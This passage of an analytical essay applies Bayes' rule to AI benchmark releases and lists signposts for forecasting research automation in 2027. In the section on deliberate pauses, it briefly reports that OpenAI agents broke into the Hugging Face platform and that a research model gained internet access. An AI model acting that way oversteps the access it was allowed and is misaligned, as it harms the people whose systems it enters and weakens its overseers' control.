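All five of these records were within 1.6 points of the line, or about six weeks of progress. Epoch fitted the line to the same records, so forecasters at the time would probably have seen somewhat larger gaps. Still, someone who already expected 14 points a year had little reason to change their forecast after any of the five.

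### The updating rule

How far to move depends on how well each competing hypothesis predicted the result. Bayes' rule in its odds form is:

odds after the release = odds before the release × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the ratio is:

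likelihood ratio = exp[d × (x − m) / σ²]

Here x is the model's gain in score, d is the difference between the gains the two hypotheses predict, and m is the midpoint of those two gains.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the index is rising by either 14 or 28 points a year, and gives the faster pace a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. After six months, the two paces predict gains of 7 and 14 points. A new model gains 12 points, and the combined noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The likelihood ratio is then about 5.4 in favor of the faster pace, which raises its odds to about 1.3 to 1, or a 57% chance.

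If a milestone is another 28 points away, it will take two years at the slower pace and one year at the faster. The forecaster's average wait falls from 21.6 months to 17.1, so even this fairly surprising release brings the expected date forward by only four and a half months. The median wait, however, drops from two years to one, because the probability of the faster pace has just passed 50%. That drop would be smaller if the forecaster allowed for paces between these two.

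After three months, the hypotheses predict gains of 3.5 and 7 points. Because these predictions are so close, a model exactly on the faster line would multiply the odds by only 2.7, compared with 50 after six months. About two thirds of possible results at three months would change the odds by less than a factor of five, while fewer than a fifth would at six months. Measured on a logarithmic scale, waiting twice as long gives four times as much evidence.

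A standard deviation of 2.5 points is realistic for Epoch's index. In mid-June 2026, its 90% range for the next record-setting model was 159.0 to 167.0, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.4. With noise of 2.5 points, about one model in six would score at least that far above the trend by chance. Someone who looks only at impressive releases will therefore see acceleration even when progress is on trend.

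### What to correct before updating

The formula's result is only as reliable as the gain entered into it. Several corrections can change the size or meaning of that gain, and it helps to make them in this order.

1. Check whether the model is simply larger. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A gain from size alone should change a forecaster's estimate of the level but not of the pace, because a company may not be able to repeat the increase.

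2. Check whether the company is catching up. A release should count towards the frontier's pace only if it beats the best earlier model from any company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* shows that on the coding test FrontierSWE v2, Fable 5.2 beat Fable 5.1 by 13.6 points but September's GPT-6 Astra by only 4.4.

3. Use the date the company finished the model, if anyone knows it. A model that a company holds back for three months and then releases exactly on a 14-point trend was 3.5 points above the trend when the company finished it. A constant delay doesn't affect the measured pace, but a lengthening delay makes progress look slower than it is.

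4. Compare models at the same computation per task. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 at maximum effort used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5. Some of its higher score may come from that extra work. One effort level lower, Fable 5.1 still beat Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort, for $2.72 a task instead of $3.76.

5. Look for saturation. On Anthropic's test of speeding up the training of a small language model, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 both managed about 69 times. Anthropic then made them start from code that was already highly optimised. Opus 5 managed 14.2 times and Mythos 5 managed 8.4, a difference that the easier version had hidden.

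6. Look for contamination, which means that the model saw test questions or answers during training. Comparing its results on private and public tasks can reveal this, though public tasks may also differ from private ones in other ways.

7. Check whether the gain carries over to unstructured work. Anthropic reports an outside test in which Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, when Opus 4.6 had found two. It also judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The task had clear goals and quick feedback, so progress on it may exaggerate progress on research in general.

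Correcting a benchmark score can also raise it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that safety filters sent about 8% of Artificial Analysis's tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score therefore measured the product customers could buy, and the underlying model was probably somewhat more capable.

A model's score on an index can change even when the model does not. In September, Artificial Analysis published three versions of its index within a week. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on the first version and 57 to 55 on the second, and both scored 53 on the third. The scores changed because the company had added harder tests, removed a saturated one and given private tests more weight. Epoch AI's scores may also shift slightly when it refits its index, even for models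 with no new results. Forecasters should compare models only within one version of an index.

### Claude Opus 4.6: a large gain with larger noise

Opus 4.6 shows that a striking result can be weak evidence for changing a forecast. METR's corrected estimate of its 50% time horizon is about 12 hours, compared with 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released ten weeks earlier. A doubling time of 4.3 months predicts a horizon of 7.8 hours for Opus 4.6, and a doubling time of half that predicts 11.6 hours, so the result seems to clearly favor the faster pace.

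But the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. When the uncertainty in Opus 4.5's score is included, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.1 doublings, while the two predictions are only about 0.6 doublings apart. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which raises a 20% chance of the faster pace to 23%. In the earlier example of a milestone one or two years away, this would shorten the average wait by about 11 days.

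METR had warned against reading such estimates too precisely. METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes on its older suite and stressed that the error bars should be taken seriously. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the first estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20 hours.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that the estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. Correcting a mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Other reasonable curves would lower them by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%.

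Better performance can lower a model's estimated time horizon. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the curve drops more steeply and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

On private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes, slightly less than the slower pace predicts. Leaving out the public tasks changed most other models' horizons by only 5% to 10%. The larger change for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from a few machine-learning problems that reward steady optimisation, which it is good at in general. Its skill on these problems was probably real and not a result of contamination, since Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that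 the model had memorised them. But those few problems had a large effect on the result.

Errors in the recorded times people take to complete the tasks could also have inflated the estimate, because the longest recorded times are more likely than others to be too long. METR estimates that correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but is very unsure how large the effect is.

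Other measures didn't support a large revision either. Todd found that Opus 4.6 was on trend or slightly below it at 80% success, and on Epoch's index it was below both the trend and the existing record. Its estimated 50% horizon was reasonable evidence that models could do longer tasks than before, but very weak evidence that the pace of progress had changed.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a real jump with several explanations

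Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later, was much harder to dismiss as noise. In its system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to its earlier models' AECI scores. The line rises by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement, was only 1.0 point above it.

A forecaster who considers only the old pace and one twice as fast would read too much into Mythos Preview's score. If the pace had doubled when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview should have scored about 5 points above the old trend line, which is close to its actual result. With noise of 2.5 points, the likelihood ratio is about 14 in favour of the faster pace. But a one-off gain of 5 points from a larger model would produce the same score, so Mythos Preview alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

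Opus 4.7 helps distinguish a general speed-up at Anthropic from a gain due to model size because it was a smaller model. A general speed-up should have raised its score by about 5.3 points too, while a gain from size should have left it near the old trend line. The table applies Bayes' rule to both releases, starting from illustrative probabilities.

| Explanation | Before Mythos Preview | After Mythos Preview | After Opus 4.7 |
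|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace, no jump | 60% | 10% | 15% |
| Old pace plus a one-off jump from a larger model | 20% | 45% | 68% |
| Lasting pace, twice as fast | 20% | 45% | 17% |

The chance of a lasting speedup more than doubles, then falls to slightly below its starting value. The table treats the errors in the two scores as independent, although Anthropic used many of the same tests for both models. It also treats a speedup as helping models of every size equally. If a new method worked mainly on the largest models, Opus 4.7 would be weaker evidence against a lasting speedup.

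Anthropic had other reasons for doubting that AI had caused the jump. It interviewed the people who made the research advances behind Mythos Preview, and they said the AI models of the time had given no significant help. Anthropic also followed up on early staff claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than claimed or different in kind, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic withheld the details of the advances, so the public can't check the most direct part of this evidence.

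A model's score reflects the tools people used to build it, so forecasters could not use Mythos Preview's score to measure how much Mythos Preview would speed up research. Opus 4.7 came out too soon for its score to reflect much of Mythos's help. To measure the speedup, forecasters had to wait for models that Anthropic built with substantial help from Mythos.

METR estimated an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Mythos Preview, from February or March. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, abstatisticalconsulting had used Anthropic's index to predict 5.5 hours for the version announced in April. METR's lower figure made some readers think the jump was smaller than expected, although the two figures were for different versions. The prediction later dropped to 4.6 hours, after Anthropic recalculated its index with 11 evaluations instead of 25.

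Before METR's result came out, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a 50% horizon of 16 hours. abstatisticalconsulting predicted 40 hours for the April version. METR's suite couldn't settle which was closer, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Writing down an expected value in advance is still good practice, because it stops forecasters from deciding afterwards what would have surprised them.

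The next releases looked more like a return to the old trend. According to the website jc-aiwiki, which summarises Anthropic's June system card, Mythos 5 had the highest AECI score so far but was on the long-run trend line. In July, Anthropic found no sign of a dramatic AI-driven acceleration in its index or its internal measures, and no sudden change with Opus 5.

METR's November report, however, supported a lasting speed-up, because Anthropic's newest internal models fitted a faster pace better than a single jump. A forecaster who had given a lasting speed-up a 17% chance in April should have raised that estimate considerably. The April estimate would still have been reasonable, because events with a 17% chance happen about one time in six, and the speed-up may have depended on AI help that came only after Mythos Preview.

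### The releases of October and November 2026

Epoch's trend analysis predates Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, but its prediction can be tested against them. The trend of 14 points a year reaches 168.2 by 18 November. If the pace had doubled after Fable 5's release in June, the frontier would be at about 174.5 by that date. Epoch's range for the next record implies noise of about 2.9 points.

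| Best score in mid-November | Likelihood ratio for the doubled pace | Chance of the doubled pace, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 168 | 0.08 | 2% |
| 171 | 0.75 | 16% |
| 174 | 6.8 | 63% |

A score of 171 would beat Fable 5 by more than eight points and the trend by nearly three. It should still make a forecaster slightly less confident that the pace has doubled, because it is closer to the score expected at the old pace than to the score expected at twice that pace.

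Gemini 4 is better evidence about Google than about the frontier. According to Hindustan Times, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, against 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierSWE v2 it scored 61.2%, 4.3 points below Astra. Google had caught up on some kinds of work but still trailed on others. The AutomationBench result could also mean that the frontier moved, but these three scores don't show how much progress to expect by that date.

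GPT-6.2 Astra came only two months after GPT-6 Astra. Over two months, a pace of 14 points a year would produce a gain of 2.3 points and a pace of 28 would produce 4.7, so even a gain of exactly 4.7 would multiply the odds favoring the faster pace by only about 1.5. The model's score on Epoch's index may also overstate its ability, since it roughly tied with Fable 5.2 there but did clearly worse on work tasks that Epoch's staff graded by hand.

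A model's average improvement can understate its gains on the tasks that matter to forecasters, as Fable 5.2 shows. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi found it little better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes but clearly better on difficult, complex or long tasks, which are closer to the work a model would have to do to automate research. One Anthropic engineer had Fable 5.2 build a prototype operating system from an empty folder, which took more than 1,000 helper agents and eight days. This shows that the model can sometimes complete a very large project, but Anthropic describes only one attempt, so the success rate is unknown. A fair comparison would also give earlier models as much computation.

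The clearest surprise of the autumn was in a narrower ability, how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. A forecast based on data up to April 2026 had a median of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the September model at probably 15 to 40 minutes, or 8 minutes to an hour after allowing for a nearly saturated set of tasks. Even 8 minutes is above the median forecast for 2028. This is good evidence that the forecast was too slow. A forecaster who used the same trend to predict other abilities should revise those predictions too, though by less.

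## Observations that would shorten or lengthen the forecasts

A signpost is an observation, named in advance, that would bring a forecast forward or push it back. Ryan Greenblatt gave one in April, when he wrote for Redwood Research that a true fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic would radically shorten his forecast. Few forecasters are this explicit. But nobody outside Anthropic could check the fourfold figure, so people who disagreed about it could not settle the question.

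### What makes a good signpost

A good signpost is specified in advance, so nobody can reinterpret the result afterwards, and public, so people with opposing views can check the same number. It should also be hard to game. A company can raise its count of code changes by setting its engineers a target, but it can't easily fake a proof checked by software.

Evidence to test a forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is needed by about the middle of that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute takes at least two years to recognize a Millennium Prize solution, so its recognition would come too late.

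A useful measure should also give different results depending on whether AI progress is fast or slow, and many popular measures don't. People with short and long timelines predicted 2025's benchmark scores about equally well, so another year of scores on the existing trend would do little to settle their dispute.

### Signposts for 2027

The table lists observations that would shorten or lengthen a forecast that extends current trends. "Source" marks a threshold that a named person or organisation has stated, and "arithmetic" marks one that comes from extending a published trend. Where neither is available, the threshold is a judgement.

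| Measure | Present reading | Would shorten forecasts | Would lengthen forecasts | Visible by | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | About 40 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Over 280 hours | Under 80 hours | June 2027 | Arithmetic |
| Best score on Epoch's index | 162.5 in September, nearly three points below a trend line that rises 14 points a year | 184 or more | 173 or less | July 2027 | Arithmetic |
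| OpenAI's pretraining loss | About 0.76 | 0.70 or less | Above 0.73 | June 2027 | 0.70: source (OpenAI); 0.73 and the date: arithmetic |
| OpenAI agents' success without help on research tasks of four to eight hours | 35% in October | 80% or more | Under 50% | Summer 2027, from May's data | 50%: arithmetic; 80%: judgement |
| Research judgement, by METR's expenditure horizon | $3,300 at most | Over $10,000 | Still under $3,300 | METR's next test, for which it has set no date | Judgement, using METR's results and budget |
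| Simulated networks with active defenders | No published results | Models succeed in most attempts | No model succeeds | End of 2027 | Judgement |
| Uplift for an AI company's technical staff | Roughly 1.3x to 5x, depending on the method | 4x or more in a controlled study | Under 2x | Mid-2027, if a company runs one | 4x: source (Greenblatt); 2x: judgement |

At the current pace, METR's time horizon would be about 150 hours in June 2027. The thresholds correspond to doubling times of 2.5 and seven months, and each is about one doubling from the trend. A single measurement can be wrong by that much, so a forecaster should wait for two or three models on the same side before revising the forecast. A low result would fit the prediction in *METR Time Horizons* that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

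Epoch's trend line reaches about 170 at the start of 2027 and 177 at the start of July. If the best score is 170 in January, it would reach 184 by July at double the trend's pace, but only 173 at the pace before reasoning models. An OpenAI loss of 0.70 by June would fit the pace since February 2026, and a loss of about 0.73 would fit the slower long-run pace.

Between March and October, the odds that an OpenAI agent would complete a real four-to-eight-hour research task without help rose 3.6-fold. The same rise over the next seven months would bring the success rate to 66% in May, and half that pace would bring it to 50%. A rate of 80% would answer much of Naam's criticism, because the 80% horizon on real work would then be nearly six hours instead of about 16 minutes. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that researchers can still change what they delegate, which could also change the success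 rate. OpenAI could make this indicator much more reliable by running each new model on the same sample of old requests.

Research judgement is the skill that current tests measure least well. An agent that matched people on the NanoGPT speedrun at METR's full $10,000 budget would be a clear advance, but it could do so by trying many cheap ideas, which would be weak evidence that it can choose expensive experiments well. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a more direct test, in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks and sometimes beat human experts. If models could do the same for ideas that a company can test only in a large training run, forecasts should shorten considerably.

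The cyber row matters most to forecasts about security. Models never completed AISI's undefended network in February 2026 but did so in six in ten attempts in May, so a similar jump on a defended network is possible within months of the first published results. Such a jump would show that the absence of defenders had mattered less than many people thought, but it would be only weak evidence about AI research.

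The same uplift figure can move two forecasts in opposite directions. Daniel Kokotajlo's August inputs imply a coding uplift of 5x by June 2027, because they start at 2x and double the excess over 1x every five months. A reading of 4x that month would therefore be slightly slower than his forecast but faster than Greenblatt's. Surveys can help only if the question leaves room for higher answers. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers at OpenAI preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model, so answers to that question can't show much further improvement. OpenAI also asked what share of their colleagues researchers would give up before giving up AI, and the median answer was 40%. That question leaves more room, since an uplift of 4x would correspond to an answer of 94% if research output grows with the square root of headcount.

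The rows for real tasks, judgement and uplift deserve the most weight, because forecasters disagree most about them. The time horizon, the index and the loss are easier to observe, but one improvement in training could move all three, so a forecaster shouldn't count them as separate evidence. It would be stronger evidence if a second company saw the same acceleration as Anthropic. If OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index, which has been rising by 16.4 points a year, rises at a rate of 28 points a year in the first half of 2027, the case that AI is speeding up research in general becomes much stronger.

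### Computing power and spending

Changes in inputs can give earlier warning than scores, since companies order chips long before they train models on them. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and cloud capacity in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the terms of its agreements with SpaceXAI, under which Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which it expects in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year to one supplier, roughly five times Anthropic's total computing and cloud spending in 2025.

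The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that an amended filing lists $895.4 billion of contractual obligations. Some of the contracts run for a decade, so headline totals like this are a weaker guide to the next two years than whether the SpaceXAI capacity arrives on time. Because Anthropic is now a listed company, its accounts for the first quarter of 2027 should show whether it did.

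Researchers can use extra chips for experiments within weeks, but a new frontier model takes longer. Help Net Security reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, which the company linked to its coding agent and a larger supply of computing power. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from October 2025, cites leaked data showing that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. If pretraining still takes about three months, and reinforcement learning and testing take a few more, a model trained on capacity delivered in December would come out around the summer of 2027.

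Growth in computing power is also limited. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold a year, which he considers unrealistic. Every three years might be feasible, but would still require roughly fivefold annual growth. Thomas Kwa assumes 2.6-fold growth in his model of research automation, so growth near fivefold in 2027 would bring his dates forward even if AI gave researchers no extra help. It would also make the cause of any acceleration harder to identify, because economists who attribute acceleration to spending and evaluators who attribute it to AI would both expect faster progress.

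### Memory and chip controls

AI data centres have made memory chips scarce. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders already take up about half of the world's memory capacity, as Android Authority reported on 3 December. IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall about 14% in 2026. Phone and computer makers are bearing much of the shortage, so expensive phones may be a sign of how much AI companies are buying and are not evidence that AI will slow down. Better evidence of a slowdown would be data centres opening late because they lack memory. Because models take time to train and test, such a delay would show up in released models six to nine months later.

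Chip controls mainly affect Chinese companies. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been renting abroad the chips they could not import. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, which makes the open-weight model Kimi K3, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these rented chips.

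That implies a present gap of about six months. Kimi K3 was available by July 2026, so a successor in early 2027 would suggest that the rule had not yet had much effect, while no successor by that summer would suggest that it had. The rule may not affect a model already in training, so the release after that one would be a better test. Open-weight models are now four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, and either result should change forecasts of when they will match today's closed models. It should hardly change forecasts for the frontier, which American companies lead.

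### Revenue

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The AI Futures Project assumes that the leading company's revenue grows at least fivefold a year, and at that rate it would have risen about 30% in those two months.

Two flat months at one company are still weak evidence about AI as a whole, because customers may have moved to a competitor. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A year of growth at that rate would multiply revenue by 4.4, which is also below the fivefold assumption but far from flat.

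The combined revenue of the frontier companies is a better indicator because it doesn't change when a customer switches between them. Todd calculates that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. If growth returned to the 2024 rate through the first half of 2027, forecasts based on revenue would lengthen, because a tenfold rise would take about two years, compared with 17 months at fivefold annual growth.

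Revenue takes longer than the other inputs to affect models, because a company has to turn it into contracts, buildings and chips before training. Cash reserves add to the delay. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, enough to pay SpaceXAI's full monthly bill for about three and a half years. Weak sales this winter would therefore be more likely to affect the models of 2028 than those of 2027, unless investors lost confidence and companies cut their orders early.

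### Deliberate pauses

Companies have also begun to slow their own development. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment.

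The AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect can be this small because smaller experiments continue, researchers keep using the models they already have, and other companies keep training. Recurring waits have a larger effect. In Gould and Bostock's simulations, waiting 14 days before using each new model in research added up to 37 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of this kind, which could eventually matter more than the six-week delay if it lasts and other companies adopt it.

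A pause delays a milestone without showing that a forecast of technical pace was wrong. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody slows down on purpose, so slow progress while companies work at full speed would count against them, but a delay caused by a pause would not. Such a delay does count against an unconditional forecast, which has to account for the chance of a pause.

A forecaster who expects the index to rise by 7 points in six months should expect a rise of about 5.4 points if all progress stops for six weeks. A gain of 5.4 points would then confirm the forecast pace of technical progress. In practice, research continues during a pause, so the next model may make up some of the shortfall.

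Forecasters could use this reasoning to excuse any missed forecast unless they limit it in advance. A sensible rule is to allow no more delay than the length of the pause plus the time needed to restart. At 14 index points a year, OpenAI's 11-day autumn pause amounts to 0.4 points of lost progress and Anthropic's six-week pause to 1.6. Both amounts are smaller than the noise in a single model's score, and neither pause could explain a milestone that arrives a year late.

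Longer pauses would lengthen the forecasts. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company will accept embedded outside evaluators but that any broader slowdown must include the whole industry. A binding agreement among the leading companies would therefore push back unconditional forecast dates far more than another delay at one of them.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in February and provides for regular risk reports and outside review of them. It also sets a threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress, defined as doubling the pace. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra thought METR's report of 5 November already showed that Anthropic had passed this threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold.

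The declaration is weaker evidence than METR's report. The policy lets Anthropic count a speed-up that it expects as well as one it has observed, and the company said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. That makes the declaration closer to a forecast than to a measurement. METR had also just used Anthropic's private data to estimate a doubling, so someone who had already changed their forecast after METR's report had little reason to change it again.

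A later statement by Anthropic, with figures, that it had observed the doubling in its current models would be much more informative, as would a withdrawal of the declaration. OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is another company milestone to check, though its value depends on whether OpenAI publishes a test in advance. If the company again defines success for itself and then announces that it has succeeded, outsiders will learn more from its agents' success rates than from the announcement.

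### Proposals for public reporting

Most of these observations depend on what companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, says the evidence on automated AI research is patchy and almost entirely disclosed voluntarily. It warns that people may be unable to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance. In March 2025, METR recommended that the US government measure how far leading AI developers had automated their research. OpenAI now argues that all frontier laboratories should have to track and publish such indicators.

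Chan and colleagues make the most detailed proposal, with 14 metrics. Some are simple records, such as the number of researchers, how a company divides its computing power, and how much of its research budget goes to capital instead of people. Others track oversight, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and how many AI errors reviewers catch. Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together because each one can mislead. A falling headcount might mean that AI has replaced researchers or that the company is short of money. If spending on agents also rose and output held steady, that would point to automation.

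Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report the most sensitive of these figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets and still show whether research was becoming more automated. But they would hide differences between companies, so an acceleration at one company would be hard to see.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposes using a published measure, pretraining loss, as a limit too. Companies would agree on a level of loss, along with other measurements, that none would pass until researchers reached a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. PYMNTS notes in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that he named no first limit and no date. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman,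 suggested measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token, which would remove the effect of how each company splits text, though companies would still need a shared set of test data.

A limit would also make loss an unreliable indicator of progress. Companies would have a reason to report a higher loss than they could achieve, or to put their effort into reinforcement learning, which can raise a model's ability while barely changing its loss. Forecasters would then see loss level off while models kept improving. Any agreement would need a second measure taken after all training, preferably by someone outside the company.

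### Evidence the public can't see

Anthropic's redactions show how far voluntary disclosure can fall short. Naam calls them irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress, and he wants laboratories to compete over how much they publish. He notes that Google DeepMind followed OpenAI in releasing success rates for its agents' real work. Sam McCandlish worries about helping competitors. That is a serious objection to publishing research methods, but a much weaker one to publishing growth rates or success rates, because these show a company's pace without revealing its methods.

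Recent events suggest that companies can publish more than they first say they can. After OpenAI released its loss figures, thezvi thought securities law might prevent Anthropic from doing the same until its quiet period ended on 14 December, but Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December.

When evidence has to stay private, a review by a second team would help more than a longer summary. Anthropic could give a sceptical team the same access as METR. Forecasts should shorten if that team also found a doubling caused mostly by AI, and lengthen if it attributed the doubling to chips and hiring instead.
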